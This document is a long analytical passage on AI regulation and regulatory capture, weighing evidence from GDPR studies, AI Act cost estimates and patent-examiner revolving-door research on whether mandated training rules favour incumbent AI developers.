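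A mandated training step leaves less room for this than a general duty to be safe, because a developer either carried out the step or did not. But someone has to choose the step, and developers know most about which ones work. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the resulting difficulty as a race. Policymakers learn about the harms of a new technology mainly by watching people use it, and meanwhile the industry grows and gains money, employees and public sympathy. By the time policymakers know what the right rule is, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Policymakers can't rely on asking the companies either. Callander cites earlier work with H. Li in which firms that hope to profit from AI are reluctant to reveal what they know about its harms, and competition makes the problem worse.

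The first companies in a market also tend to be the first to gain political influence. Like Dickinson, Callander expects them to lobby for standards that suit their own methods, and adds that later entrants may copy the established approach to be safe. If a law required human feedback in training, a start-up with a better method based on a model's judgments would have to pay for human raters anyway or persuade the legislature to amend the law, and its investors might prefer that it use the familiar method from the start. Callander gives no data on how often politics has kept a technology from changing in this way, but the mechanism fits prescriptive rules better than performance rules.

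### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs. Imagine a rule that adds $1 per customer to a large firm's costs and $3 to those of its smaller rivals. If the rivals' higher costs allow the market price to rise by $2, the large firm earns an extra dollar on each customer it keeps. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the firm's average cost does, and by enough to make up for lost sales. It can also be cheaper than selling at a loss to drive rivals out, since it works even if the rivals stay in the market. In their introduction to the collection on Stigler, Lancieri and Zingales say that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to gain this kind of advantage.

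A developer pays for a mandated training step such as filtering once per model, however many people use the model, so the cost does not directly affect what it charges for one more user. An established firm benefits mainly if the cost keeps a competitor out. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in revenue and makes a profit of 30 cents on each extra dollar of sales. If a rule costs it $20 million but deters an entrant that would have taken 1% of its sales, the firm keeps $30 million in profit it would have lost and comes out $10 million ahead. If its only serious competitors are other giants that can easily pay, it loses $20 million with no offsetting gain.

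Companies that want a rule for this reason can't easily say so, but they may not need to if others support it on moral grounds. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic explanation in 1983, using bans on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because legal shops were closed. Politicians could help both groups while citing only the Baptists' arguments, and the two groups did not have to meet or like each other.

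The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some companies may share their concerns. It attributes the companies' motive to competition, reporting that the lead in AI has passed among five or six firms, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Firms under that much pressure might well want protection. However, the institute gives no example of an AI company that obtained a rule this way, and it uses the danger of capture to argue for private governance, which it would probably favour anyway.

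Yandle's theory also doesn't settle whether the Baptists are right. If Sunday drinking did enough harm, the ban could have been worthwhile even though criminals profited from it. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, that would be weak capture at most. Likewise, a training rule that prevented many attacks with biological weapons could be a good rule even if some of its supporters were self-interested.

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, the reasons are the field's technical complexity, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few companies. Each strengthens a mechanism described above. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies' knowledge. High stakes strengthen the moral case, and the summary cites surveys in which 62% to 79% of the public support regulation.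 Concentration makes it easier for firms to organize.

These conditions also help companies that want weak rules. A laboratory can use its technical knowledge to persuade officials that a filter is unworkable, and a small group of firms can organize against a bill as easily as for one. Metcalf's definition requires that powerful organizations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, so it fits a rule that shuts out competitors better than a rule that never passes. Carpenter and Moss's category of corrosive capture covers the rule that never passes, so Metcalf's reasons for concern apply more widely than his definition.

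### What a $20 million rule does to entry

The size of the problem depends on the figures involved. Suppose, for illustration, that a training rule costs every covered developer, large or small, $20 million.

| Developer | Comparison | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Large established firm | $10 billion in revenue | 0.2% |
| Firm just above a coverage threshold | $500 million in revenue | 4% |
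| Small firm, if the law has no threshold | $100 million in revenue | 20% |
| New frontier developer | $1 billion in training costs | 2% |
| Start-up adapting an existing model | $5 million in development costs | 400% |

Without an exemption, the small firm pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. A coverage threshold of $500 million in revenue removes the worst cases, because no covered firm would then pay more than 4% of its revenue. That could still be a large share of profit. A firm with $500 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin earns $100 million, and it would spend a fifth of that on compliance. A firm just below the threshold would have to grow to about $600 million in revenue before it earned more than it did while exempt. Some firms might stop growing for a while, or sell themselves to a larger company that already complies.

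Revenue is only a rough guide to whether a developer can pay. A developer enters the market if the profit it expects, V, is greater than the cost of the rule, F, plus its other costs of entry, K. The rule therefore stops only developers for which V is greater than K but less than K + F.

For a new frontier developer, K is at least $1 billion. A rule costing $20 million would stop it only if it expected to earn between $1 billion and $1.02 billion, and few investors can forecast that precisely. The same rule would stop the start-up with $5 million in development costs if it expected to earn between $5 million and $25 million, a range that might include most businesses of its kind.

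Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* why the frontier is already hard to enter. Training a model costs a great deal and serving one more user costs very little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while competition among less capable models should be intense. A mandated training step would therefore do the least damage to competition at the frontier, where most proposals aim it, and the most among smaller developers if legislators set the threshold for coverage too low or left it out.

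The burden could also be larger than the $20 million figure, because a developer may have to repeat the step for each model or wait for an inspection. Repeating the step for five models a year would cost a laboratory $100 million. If a developer has spent $1 billion and an inspection delays release by six months, the capital alone costs it $50 million at an annual rate of 10%, more than the step itself. Delay is worse for a start-up that has no other product to sell in the meantime. A government that wants to protect competition might therefore do more good by speeding up its reviews than by making the training step cheaper.

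A rule with these effects could still be worth having. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman cites American drug safety rules and the 2010 bank reforms as regulation that may do good on balance even though it burdens small firms more. Estimating how large those effects have been in practice requires statistical evidence.

### Why a firm might work on the record

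The paper-compliance objection depends on a different theory. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In the usual example, teachers who are paid according to test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity or clear speech, which the tests do not cover.

A simplified version of the model works for AI. A developer divides its effort between r, the work that appears in the compliance record, and s, safety work that the regulator cannot see, such as looking for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to list. The regulator rewards each unit of r at a rate b, in practice by not imposing a fine. The developer also has its own reasons to do safety work, such as its reputation or fear of lawsuits, and these are worth m for each unit of s. The developer chooses r and s to maximize

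b × r + m × s − (r²/2 + s²/2 + θ × r × s)

The terms in brackets are the cost of effort. The number θ measures how far the two kinds of work compete, for instance because the same engineers do both. If the developer does some of each, its unseen safety work is

s = (m − θ × b) / (1 − θ²)

When θ is positive, a larger reward for records reduces unseen safety work. Let m be 6 and θ be 0.5. With no reward for records, the developer does 6 units of unseen safety work and no recorded work. If the regulator sets the reward, b, at 9, the developer does 8 units of recorded work and 2 units of unseen safety work. Total work rises from 6 units to 10, and an inspector would see a great improvement, but unseen safety work falls by two-thirds.

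Whether the model is now less safe depends on how much the recorded work adds to safety. Suppose each unit of it adds v, while each unit of unseen work adds 1. Total safety was 6 before the rule and is 2 + 8v after it, so the rule helps only if v is more than 0.5. In general, v must be greater than θ, which means the required step must add more to safety than the work it displaces. A step worth 0.75 would raise total safety to 8, while one worth 0.25 would reduce it to 4. Experiments on actual models can help estimate v, at least for particular steps.

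The answer changes if the two kinds of work help each other. Engineers who keep detailed logs may find faults they would otherwise have missed, in which case θ is negative and rewarding records also increases unseen safety work. The answer also changes if the developer had no interest in safety to begin with. When m is zero, there is no unseen work to displace, and any step with a value above zero makes the model safer. The complaint that paperwork distracts laboratories from safety therefore assumes that they care about it to some extent.

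*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay posted on an internet forum, argues that AI rules will almost certainly be misdirected and will reduce effective safety effort. It describes its stories more as illustrations of patterns than as predictions. In terms of the model, the essay assumes that v is small, θ is large and developers are already doing useful work for their own reasons. Each of these conditions could be false for a given rule and company. θ is probably higher in a small laboratory, where one engineer may have to both keep the records and test the model, than in a large one that can hire a compliance department. If so, the firms least able to afford the paperwork would also lose the most safety work to it.

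Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task can't be measured, it may be best to reward the measurable one only weakly. For a training rule, that would mean modest penalties for gaps in the records, with large penalties reserved for unsafe results that someone can detect.

### Symbolic compliance and auditing

In the multitask model, the regulator's measure is fixed, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how firms can influence it. She studied American law on workplace discrimination, starting with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but did not clearly define what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, often on the advice of personnel managers and lawyers. Judges came to accept these structures as evidence that an employer treated people fairly, sometimes without asking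 whether they worked. Edelman called the structures symbolic because they signalled attention to the law, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

Edelman's account applies most directly to vague laws, where somebody has to decide what counts as compliance. The American laws that require AI developers to write their own safety frameworks are a good candidate. If most large laboratories publish similar frameworks, an attorney general or a judge may come to treat such a framework as proof of reasonable care.

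A mandated training step leaves less to interpret, but companies could still influence the rule before it becomes law. Laboratories might adopt a method and describe it as good practice, and legislators looking for something concrete to require might then mandate it. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' privacy technologies, evaluations and alignment techniques also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence". Alignment techniques, which include human feedback, are methods of making a model behave as its developers intend. A method can make a model safer and still help a company persuade legislators that no further requirements are needed.

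In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that auditors often cannot check what the public cares about, so they check the organization's system for controlling it. Organizations then arrange themselves so that auditors have something to check. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, one department produces documents for the auditor while everyone else carries on as before. In colonization, the audit affects the work itself, and people begin to choose tasks that are easy to document.

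Under a rule on human feedback, a compliance officer might write up a training run that the engineers would have done anyway, which wastes a little money and doesn't change the training. Alternatively, engineers might spend their time collecting ratings, which are easy to count, instead of doing a less orderly search for unknown dangers. The second outcome, which is the one in the multitask example, is worse. It is also harder for an auditor to discover, because the records are accurate and the staff did the work.

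### The case for prescriptive rules

One advantage of prescriptive rules is certainty, which helps answer the objection that they favour incumbents. A developer that knows it must run a particular filter can budget for it before buying computing power. Under a duty to take "appropriate" measures, it may finish a $1 billion training run and then learn that the regulator expected something else. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators start with principles, and they assume that frontier developers can cope with this uncertainty. That assumption is reasonable for a company with a large legal department. They add that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

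A flexible rule may well burden small firms more than a prescriptive one. Suppose that designing and defending a safety plan takes $5 million in experts' time, while running a filter that the government has specified and published costs $500,000. A firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it under the flexible rule and 1% under the prescriptive one, so the flexible rule would favour incumbents. This depends on the government choosing a method that anyone can use. If only a large laboratory had the data or software to run it, the prescriptive rule would no longer have this advantage for small firms.

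Enforcement is also easier, which matters because Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. But assessment takes expertise too, and an agency has to repeat it for every company, whereas it can hire outside specialists once to help write a rule.

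Clear rules may even reduce one kind of capture. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that standards that rely on officials' discretion leave more room for informal influence, especially where regulators and AI workers mix socially. An official who has lunch with a laboratory's staff may be persuaded that their plan is adequate, but is harder to persuade that they ran a filter when the logs show they did not. Laffont and Tirole's advice to reduce what a firm can gain from a friendly agency also supports clear rules.

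These benefits last only as long as the required step remains a good idea. Dickinson argues that legislators who regulate a new technology early commit to answers before the questions have settled. American agencies then struggle to update their rules, because each change requires long procedures and may end up in court. A training method can become obsolete in a year or two. Developers would then have to keep paying for the old step while using a better one, and the record would become less informative about safety.

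*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, argues that a precise rule takes more work to write than a general standard but less work to apply. The extra work is worthwhile when many people will use the rule many times. At the frontier, a handful of developers train a modest number of models and change their methods often, so a detailed rule might see little use before it went out of date. The many smaller firms that adapt existing models do similar things repeatedly and would get more value from clear instructions, but coverage thresholds usually exempt them.

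## Statistical studies of regulation, firm size and market concentration

Economists have measured the effects of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on large and small firms more closely than those of any other technology law. The GDPR limits how organizations collect, store and share information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Unlike the American AI laws, it applies to firms of any size, and it affects more than 20 million of them, according to slides by the economist Jiménez Hernández. If compliance costs hold back small firms, studies of the GDPR should find evidence of it.

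The slides also cite surveys in which compliance cost small and medium-sized businesses about $1.7 million and large ones more than $70 million. At those figures, a large firm pays about 41 times as much, so its burden is lighter relative to its size only if it is more than 41 times as big, as many large firms are.

Most studies of the GDPR compare firms it covers with firms it doesn't, before and after the compliance deadline. If investment deals fall by 10 in Europe and rise by 10 in the United States, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 deals. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law and that the law didn't affect the comparison group. Johnson (2023), in a survey of the field titled *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains that the second assumption is often false because the GDPR covers any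 foreign firm that targets Europeans, and some international companies apply its standards everywhere.

### Website suppliers

Websites buy advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and other services from outside companies, which often receive data about the sites' visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. Their software opened each homepage as a French visitor would and logged the outside companies it contacted. They ran it just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December 2018.

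Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Small suppliers lost the most. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The index for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171 in that first week. Both numbers are very low, partly because a site can use many suppliers at once. For example, Google's advertising platform was on 78% of sites but had only 14.5% of the advertising relationships.

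| Category | Index before the GDPR | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The overall rise had disappeared by the end of the year, although part of the increase lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Google and Facebook accounted for all of the initial increase, since the index for other companies fell slightly.

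The one-week estimate is the more reliable. Johnson and colleagues had no valid comparison group and only one set of observations from before the deadline, but three-quarters of the cut in suppliers happened within days of the deadline, and another cause is hard to think of. Much else could have changed over the following six months. Sites' use of suppliers had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so a site that was back to 14.5 suppliers in December may still have had fewer than it would have had without the law.

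Weak enforcement is another possible reason for the recovery. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Website owners may have dropped small suppliers because they feared fines, then gone back to them when no fines came. With active inspectors, the concentration might have lasted.

*European privacy law and global markets for data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, with Google gaining market share while most firms lost it. The finding that concentration rose is therefore fairly secure. Johnson and colleagues' data contain no prices, so they can't show whether customers paid more.

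### Apps that left and apps that never came

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third from 2.8 million at the end of 2017, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left had few users, with about 3.3% of the market between them, and the loss of new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed, since otherwise they would have abandoned mainly the failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps. This estimate depends on a model of consumer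 choice that treats the missing apps as a random sample.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of its software, and in 2018 it began removing old apps for the first time in the store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR deadline. There was no comparable drop in Apple's store, where outdated apps had always been removed.

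Janßen and colleagues had considered the changes to Google's policies that they knew of and judged that these came too early or too late to matter. They also pointed out that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive data disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. Apps with few recent updates were also more likely to disappear. But Google's purge would produce the same patterns, because it targeted outdated apps and apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy.

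Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because quarterly entry also halved in Apple's store, where the purge had no effect. Something must have affected both stores. The GDPR is a plausible cause, although the decline began well before its deadline, which Janßen and colleagues attribute to developers anticipating the law. A maturing market could also have reduced entry, and the data cannot rule this out because no part of the world was clearly untouched by the law and available for comparison.

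They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect. The answers are still direct evidence that the law deterred some products, though probably on a smaller scale than in the headline figures for the store.

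### Investment in young companies

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, the first paper on venture investment by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), compared deals in the EU with deals in the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. It estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of weekly deals by 17.6% and the average amount raised in each by 39.6%.

The final version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and gave a larger estimate. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, monthly deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. They fell by 30.3% for companies up to three years old and by about 31% for companies that relied more on data. The decline was largest in the first six months and partly persisted for another six.

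The same estimate would result if European deals stayed level at 100 while American deals grew from 100 to 135, so it does not show that Europe lost a quarter of its deals. The estimate would also exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money from Europe to the United States, because each such deal would lower the European count and raise the American one. A comparison with countries outside both regions gave a similar result, which makes it less likely that such moves account for most of the gap.

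In a later summary of their work, Jia, Jin and Wagman report that, relative to the United States, deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2% and deals with investors from the company's own country fell by 12.1%. They suggest that local investors could judge the law's costs and enforcement better than distant ones. First funding rounds, which help new companies start, fell by 17.8%. The researchers also warn against generalizing the results to other laws, because countries differ in what they require and how they enforce it.

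A general downturn in European business might have caused some of this. To account for that, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, also compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. A downturn that hit all European industries equally would cancel out in this comparison. They still found, in the industries most exposed to the law, a relative decline of 19.2% in funding rounds that had American investors and no European ones. Fewer deals probably mean fewer new competitors, but that is an inference, since some companies can grow without venture capital.

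### Data costs and profits

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used a large cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare EU firms that operated only at home with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than the American firms.

They calculated from these changes that the law had made data 22% more expensive on average, with smaller increases for larger firms. But most firms spend little on data, so their overall production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing. An increase of this size would hurt a business with thin margins but would seldom force it to close.

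Demirer and colleagues counted only variable costs, which change with the amount of data a firm uses. They left out the fixed costs behind the incumbency objection, such as the cost of hiring a data protection officer. Large firms apparently had an advantage in variable costs too, so the gap in total costs may be wider than these estimates imply. The comparison also leaves out multinationals, which include most of the dominant technology companies.

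Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied more than 276,000 patent-holding firms outside the EU to see whether profits fell further in industries that sold more to European consumers. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales did not change, which suggests that the cause was compliance costs rather than lost customers. Smaller companies bore most of the burden. The effect faded after about a year, as one would expect if much of the spending was a one-off.

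An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8% fall in profits across all exposed firms and almost twice that for small technology companies. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The estimates cover different groups, so they aren't directly comparable, but the size of the effect depends on choices about data and method. Frey and Presidente do not insist that the GDPR caused the decline. Both versions report a greater burden on small firms.

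In his survey, Johnson concludes that the GDPR hurt competition by harming smaller firms more and by concentrating the market for website suppliers. His conclusion is reasonable for the short run. There is much weaker evidence of a lasting change in which firms dominate a market, because the studies that tracked effects over time mostly found that they shrank.

### From a privacy law to a training rule

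A rise in Google's market share is not evidence that Google captured the people who wrote the GDPR. Websites may have kept Google because its products were better, or because they thought a large company was less likely to get them into legal trouble. Neither reason requires influence over the law, so market shares alone cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Regulators also enforced the law against Google. Johnson reports that by September 2022, Amazon, Meta and Google had received the seven largest GDPR fines.

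In AI, a researcher would also have to account for market concentration that predates the rules. Vipra and Korinek attribute this concentration to the cost of training and to shortages of specialized chips, data and skilled people. If the number of frontier developers fell from six to five in the year after a training rule took effect, the rule would be only one of several possible causes. Vipra and Korinek also point out that concentration could benefit safety, because developers under less competitive pressure might release models less hastily.

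The GDPR is also a poor match for a mandated training step. It requires firms to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" but lets them work out what those are, so it is closer to the management-based duties in California's law. Some of its burden came from this vagueness. INFORMS lists uncertainty about acceptable ways to comply among the possible reasons investors held back, and a law that named a particular data filter would leave less of that uncertainty. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence about existing AI laws than about the mandated training steps that critics fear.

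A law that exempts small developers could still lead customers to prefer large ones. Much as websites preferred Google, a hospital might prefer a language model from a large laboratory that publishes a safety framework, because the hospital's lawyers would find that choice easier to defend. The exemption would save a small developer money but would not reassure its customers.

### Firm size and exemptions in the United States

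Evidence from other industries suggests that the burden of compliance does not simply shrink as a firm grows. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of payroll that American employers spent on complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. It combines records of the occupations at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. For example, a compliance officer's salary counts fully as compliance spending, while a manager's counts only in part.

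Compliance work accounted for an average of 1.34% of the wage bill. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so it was highest for medium-sized employers. One likely reason is that the smallest firms are exempt from many rules and attract fewer inspections, while the largest spread the work over more staff. The figures leave out people whom the rules discouraged from starting a business, and a payroll measure does not directly capture fees to outside lawyers.

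California's AI law could produce a similar pattern, with the heaviest relative burden on a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold.

Exemptions can also discourage growth, as American accounting rules have shown. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. Regulators delayed the requirement for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

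Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies exempt from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act acted as if they wanted to stay below its size threshold. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news than comparable companies. Iliev (2010) compared firms on either side of the threshold and found that Section 404 led firms to report earnings more cautiously, which was one of the law's aims, but reduced the market value of small firms on balance. The law therefore changed more than paperwork, but investors thought it cost these firms more than it was worth.

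Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimated the cost of disclosure and governance rules from the crowding of companies just below several thresholds where such rules begin to apply. A company that gives up growth to avoid a rule shows roughly how much it expects the rule to cost. They estimated that the rules together cost a typical listed company 4.1% of its market value. Even so, these costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies.

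AI developers near a $500 million threshold would have a similar incentive to stay below it, but might find it harder to do so. A company can reduce the value of its traded shares by paying out cash, whereas holding down revenue means turning customers away. A laboratory whose revenue doubles every year would also delay crossing the threshold by only a few months. The incentive would matter more to a slower-growing company.

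Studies of new businesses across the whole economy disagree. Bailey and Thomas (2017) and Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) both used a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and matches them to industries. Bailey and Thomas found fewer new firms in industries where regulation had grown. Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that regulation explained little or none of the decline in American start-ups. Trivial and ruinous requirements count the same in this measure, so neither result is much of a guide to the effect of any particular rule.

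### What AI rules cost

The European Commission published its main cost estimates for the AI Act with its proposal in 2021. It expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, and verification to add another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS estimated that some firms would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the procedures and records a company uses to control its own work) and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

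Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, used the study's figures to reach a far more pessimistic conclusion. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), he estimated that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. He wrote that a business with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit.

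Laurer, Renda and Yeung of CEPS replied that Mueller had misread their numbers. Compliance would add about 17% to the cost of an AI system only if the system was high-risk and its developer had previously done none of the required work. They expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. At 10%, the average cost across all AI investment would be at most 1.7%. Their reply answers the claim about the European economy, but Mueller's figure of €400,000 could be about right for a small company whose only product is high-risk and which has no quality management system.

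Neither side estimated the cost of rules for frontier developers. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added those duties in later negotiations.

Most of these sums are small compared with the cost of frontier training. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A €330,000 quality management system would cost well under 0.1% of $1 billion.

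An estimate of compliance costs under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice has to start from the staff that a safety framework needs. If a developer employs 25 people at $400,000 each to write the framework, test models against it and deal with regulators, the annual cost is $10 million, or 2% of revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold. A newcomer might have to hire the whole team, while established laboratories already employ people to do much of this work.

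The cost of an actual training step is easier to estimate, because some developers have published what they spent. For the specimen rule on human feedback, the best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers, and the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, the model they started from. Laboratories now spend far more on reinforcement learning, largely to make models more capable, but a run this small would satisfy a rule that specified no amount.

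Filtering can also take little computing. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, and the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The computing for filtering grows with the amount of text, while that for training grows with the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. The same filter could take up to about 7% of the computing for a model with 1 billion weights and less than 0.01% for one with 700 billion. Consistent with the incumbency objection, filtering would take a larger share of small developers' computing, but they would use much less computing in total.

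On these numbers, the direct cost of a rule requiring either step would be unlikely by itself to keep a serious competitor out of the frontier market. Waiting for an inspector, losing useful data to a crude filter, or having to prove that the step was done properly could be a larger burden.

Direct evidence on how AI laws affect market entry will take longer. California's law and the EU AI Office's enforcement powers both date only from 2026, so a before-and-after comparison would cover only months. The American laws also cover so few developers that one company's success or failure could decide the result. The EU's rules for high-risk systems should be easier to study once they apply in December 2027, because they will cover many firms of different sizes, and researchers can compare these firms with others that sell similar software only outside Europe. Researchers would need to start collecting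 data well before the deadline because investors may react early, as investors in consumer-facing companies did when they cut back on European deals between the GDPR's adoption and its enforcement.

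## Studies of regulators that came to depend on the firms they oversee

To tell whether a regulator favoured anyone, researchers need to see its decisions and find out how the products it approved turned out, because market shares and profits can show only who gained from a rule. Patents, banking, aviation and drug approval are useful fields to study because officials there judge technical work that the firms usually understand better than the officials do.

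### Patent examiners and their next jobs

The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it deals with is often called the revolving door. It could make officials lenient, because they hope for a job at one of those firms, or strict, if firms prefer to hire people who have shown that they know the rules and can find faults.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tested this at the US Patent and Trademark Office, using just over a million applications from 2001 to 2015. Examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and have output targets, so their approval is mostly a formality. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications on inventors' behalf. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000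 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. The cover sheets of the office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is.

Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each patent examiner's decisions on applications from a future employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, and allowed for each firm's usual success rate. A simple comparison of grant rates could mislead, because an examiner who later joined a firm might have been generous to everyone, or the firm might have filed unusually good applications. The office also assigns applications within a specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick out easy cases from firms they liked.

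With both adjustments, an examiner was 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent if the law firm later hired them. The average grant rate was 63%. Estimates with fewer adjustments were as high as 11.9 points.

Several other results make it unlikely that examiners approved more of a firm's applications, and later applied to work there, because they admired its work. Examiners were also about 5 points more lenient towards other firms in their future employer's postal district, which might have hired them but did not. Leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years, and admiration for a firm is unlikely to follow the business cycle. Examiners who later left tended to find work near their old colleges, and they also favoured firms there while they were examiners. Those who stayed showed no such preference.

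The extra patents seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common though rough measure of quality. They were also broader. Examination usually narrows a patent by adding about 65 words to its shortest independent claim. It added 12 to 14 fewer words to the claims of future employers, although errors in the data make this result less certain.

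This is strong evidence of leniency, but it only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires intent and action by the industry. The data contain no evidence that law firms asked for favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that no bargain is necessary, since an examiner may avoid annoying a potential employer. The effect on the whole patent system was probably small, because only 7% of applications went to examiners who later left to practise, and most of those came from firms other than the one that later hired the examiner.

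Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that governments should ban officials from taking such jobs. A ban could discourage talented people from joining the agency, and the hope of a better job may make officials work harder. Examiners who later left granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' did, not counting patents they granted to future or prospective employers.

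Evidence from other agencies is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies that found no sign of capture among bank examiners, and one that found that law firms defending companies against the US securities regulator tended to hire its harsher prosecutors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) similarly finds that whether these moves are desirable can depend on the agency. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off, since barring its staff from joining laboratories could limit capture but might also make it hard to hire anyone who can read a training log.

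### Banks that measure their own risk

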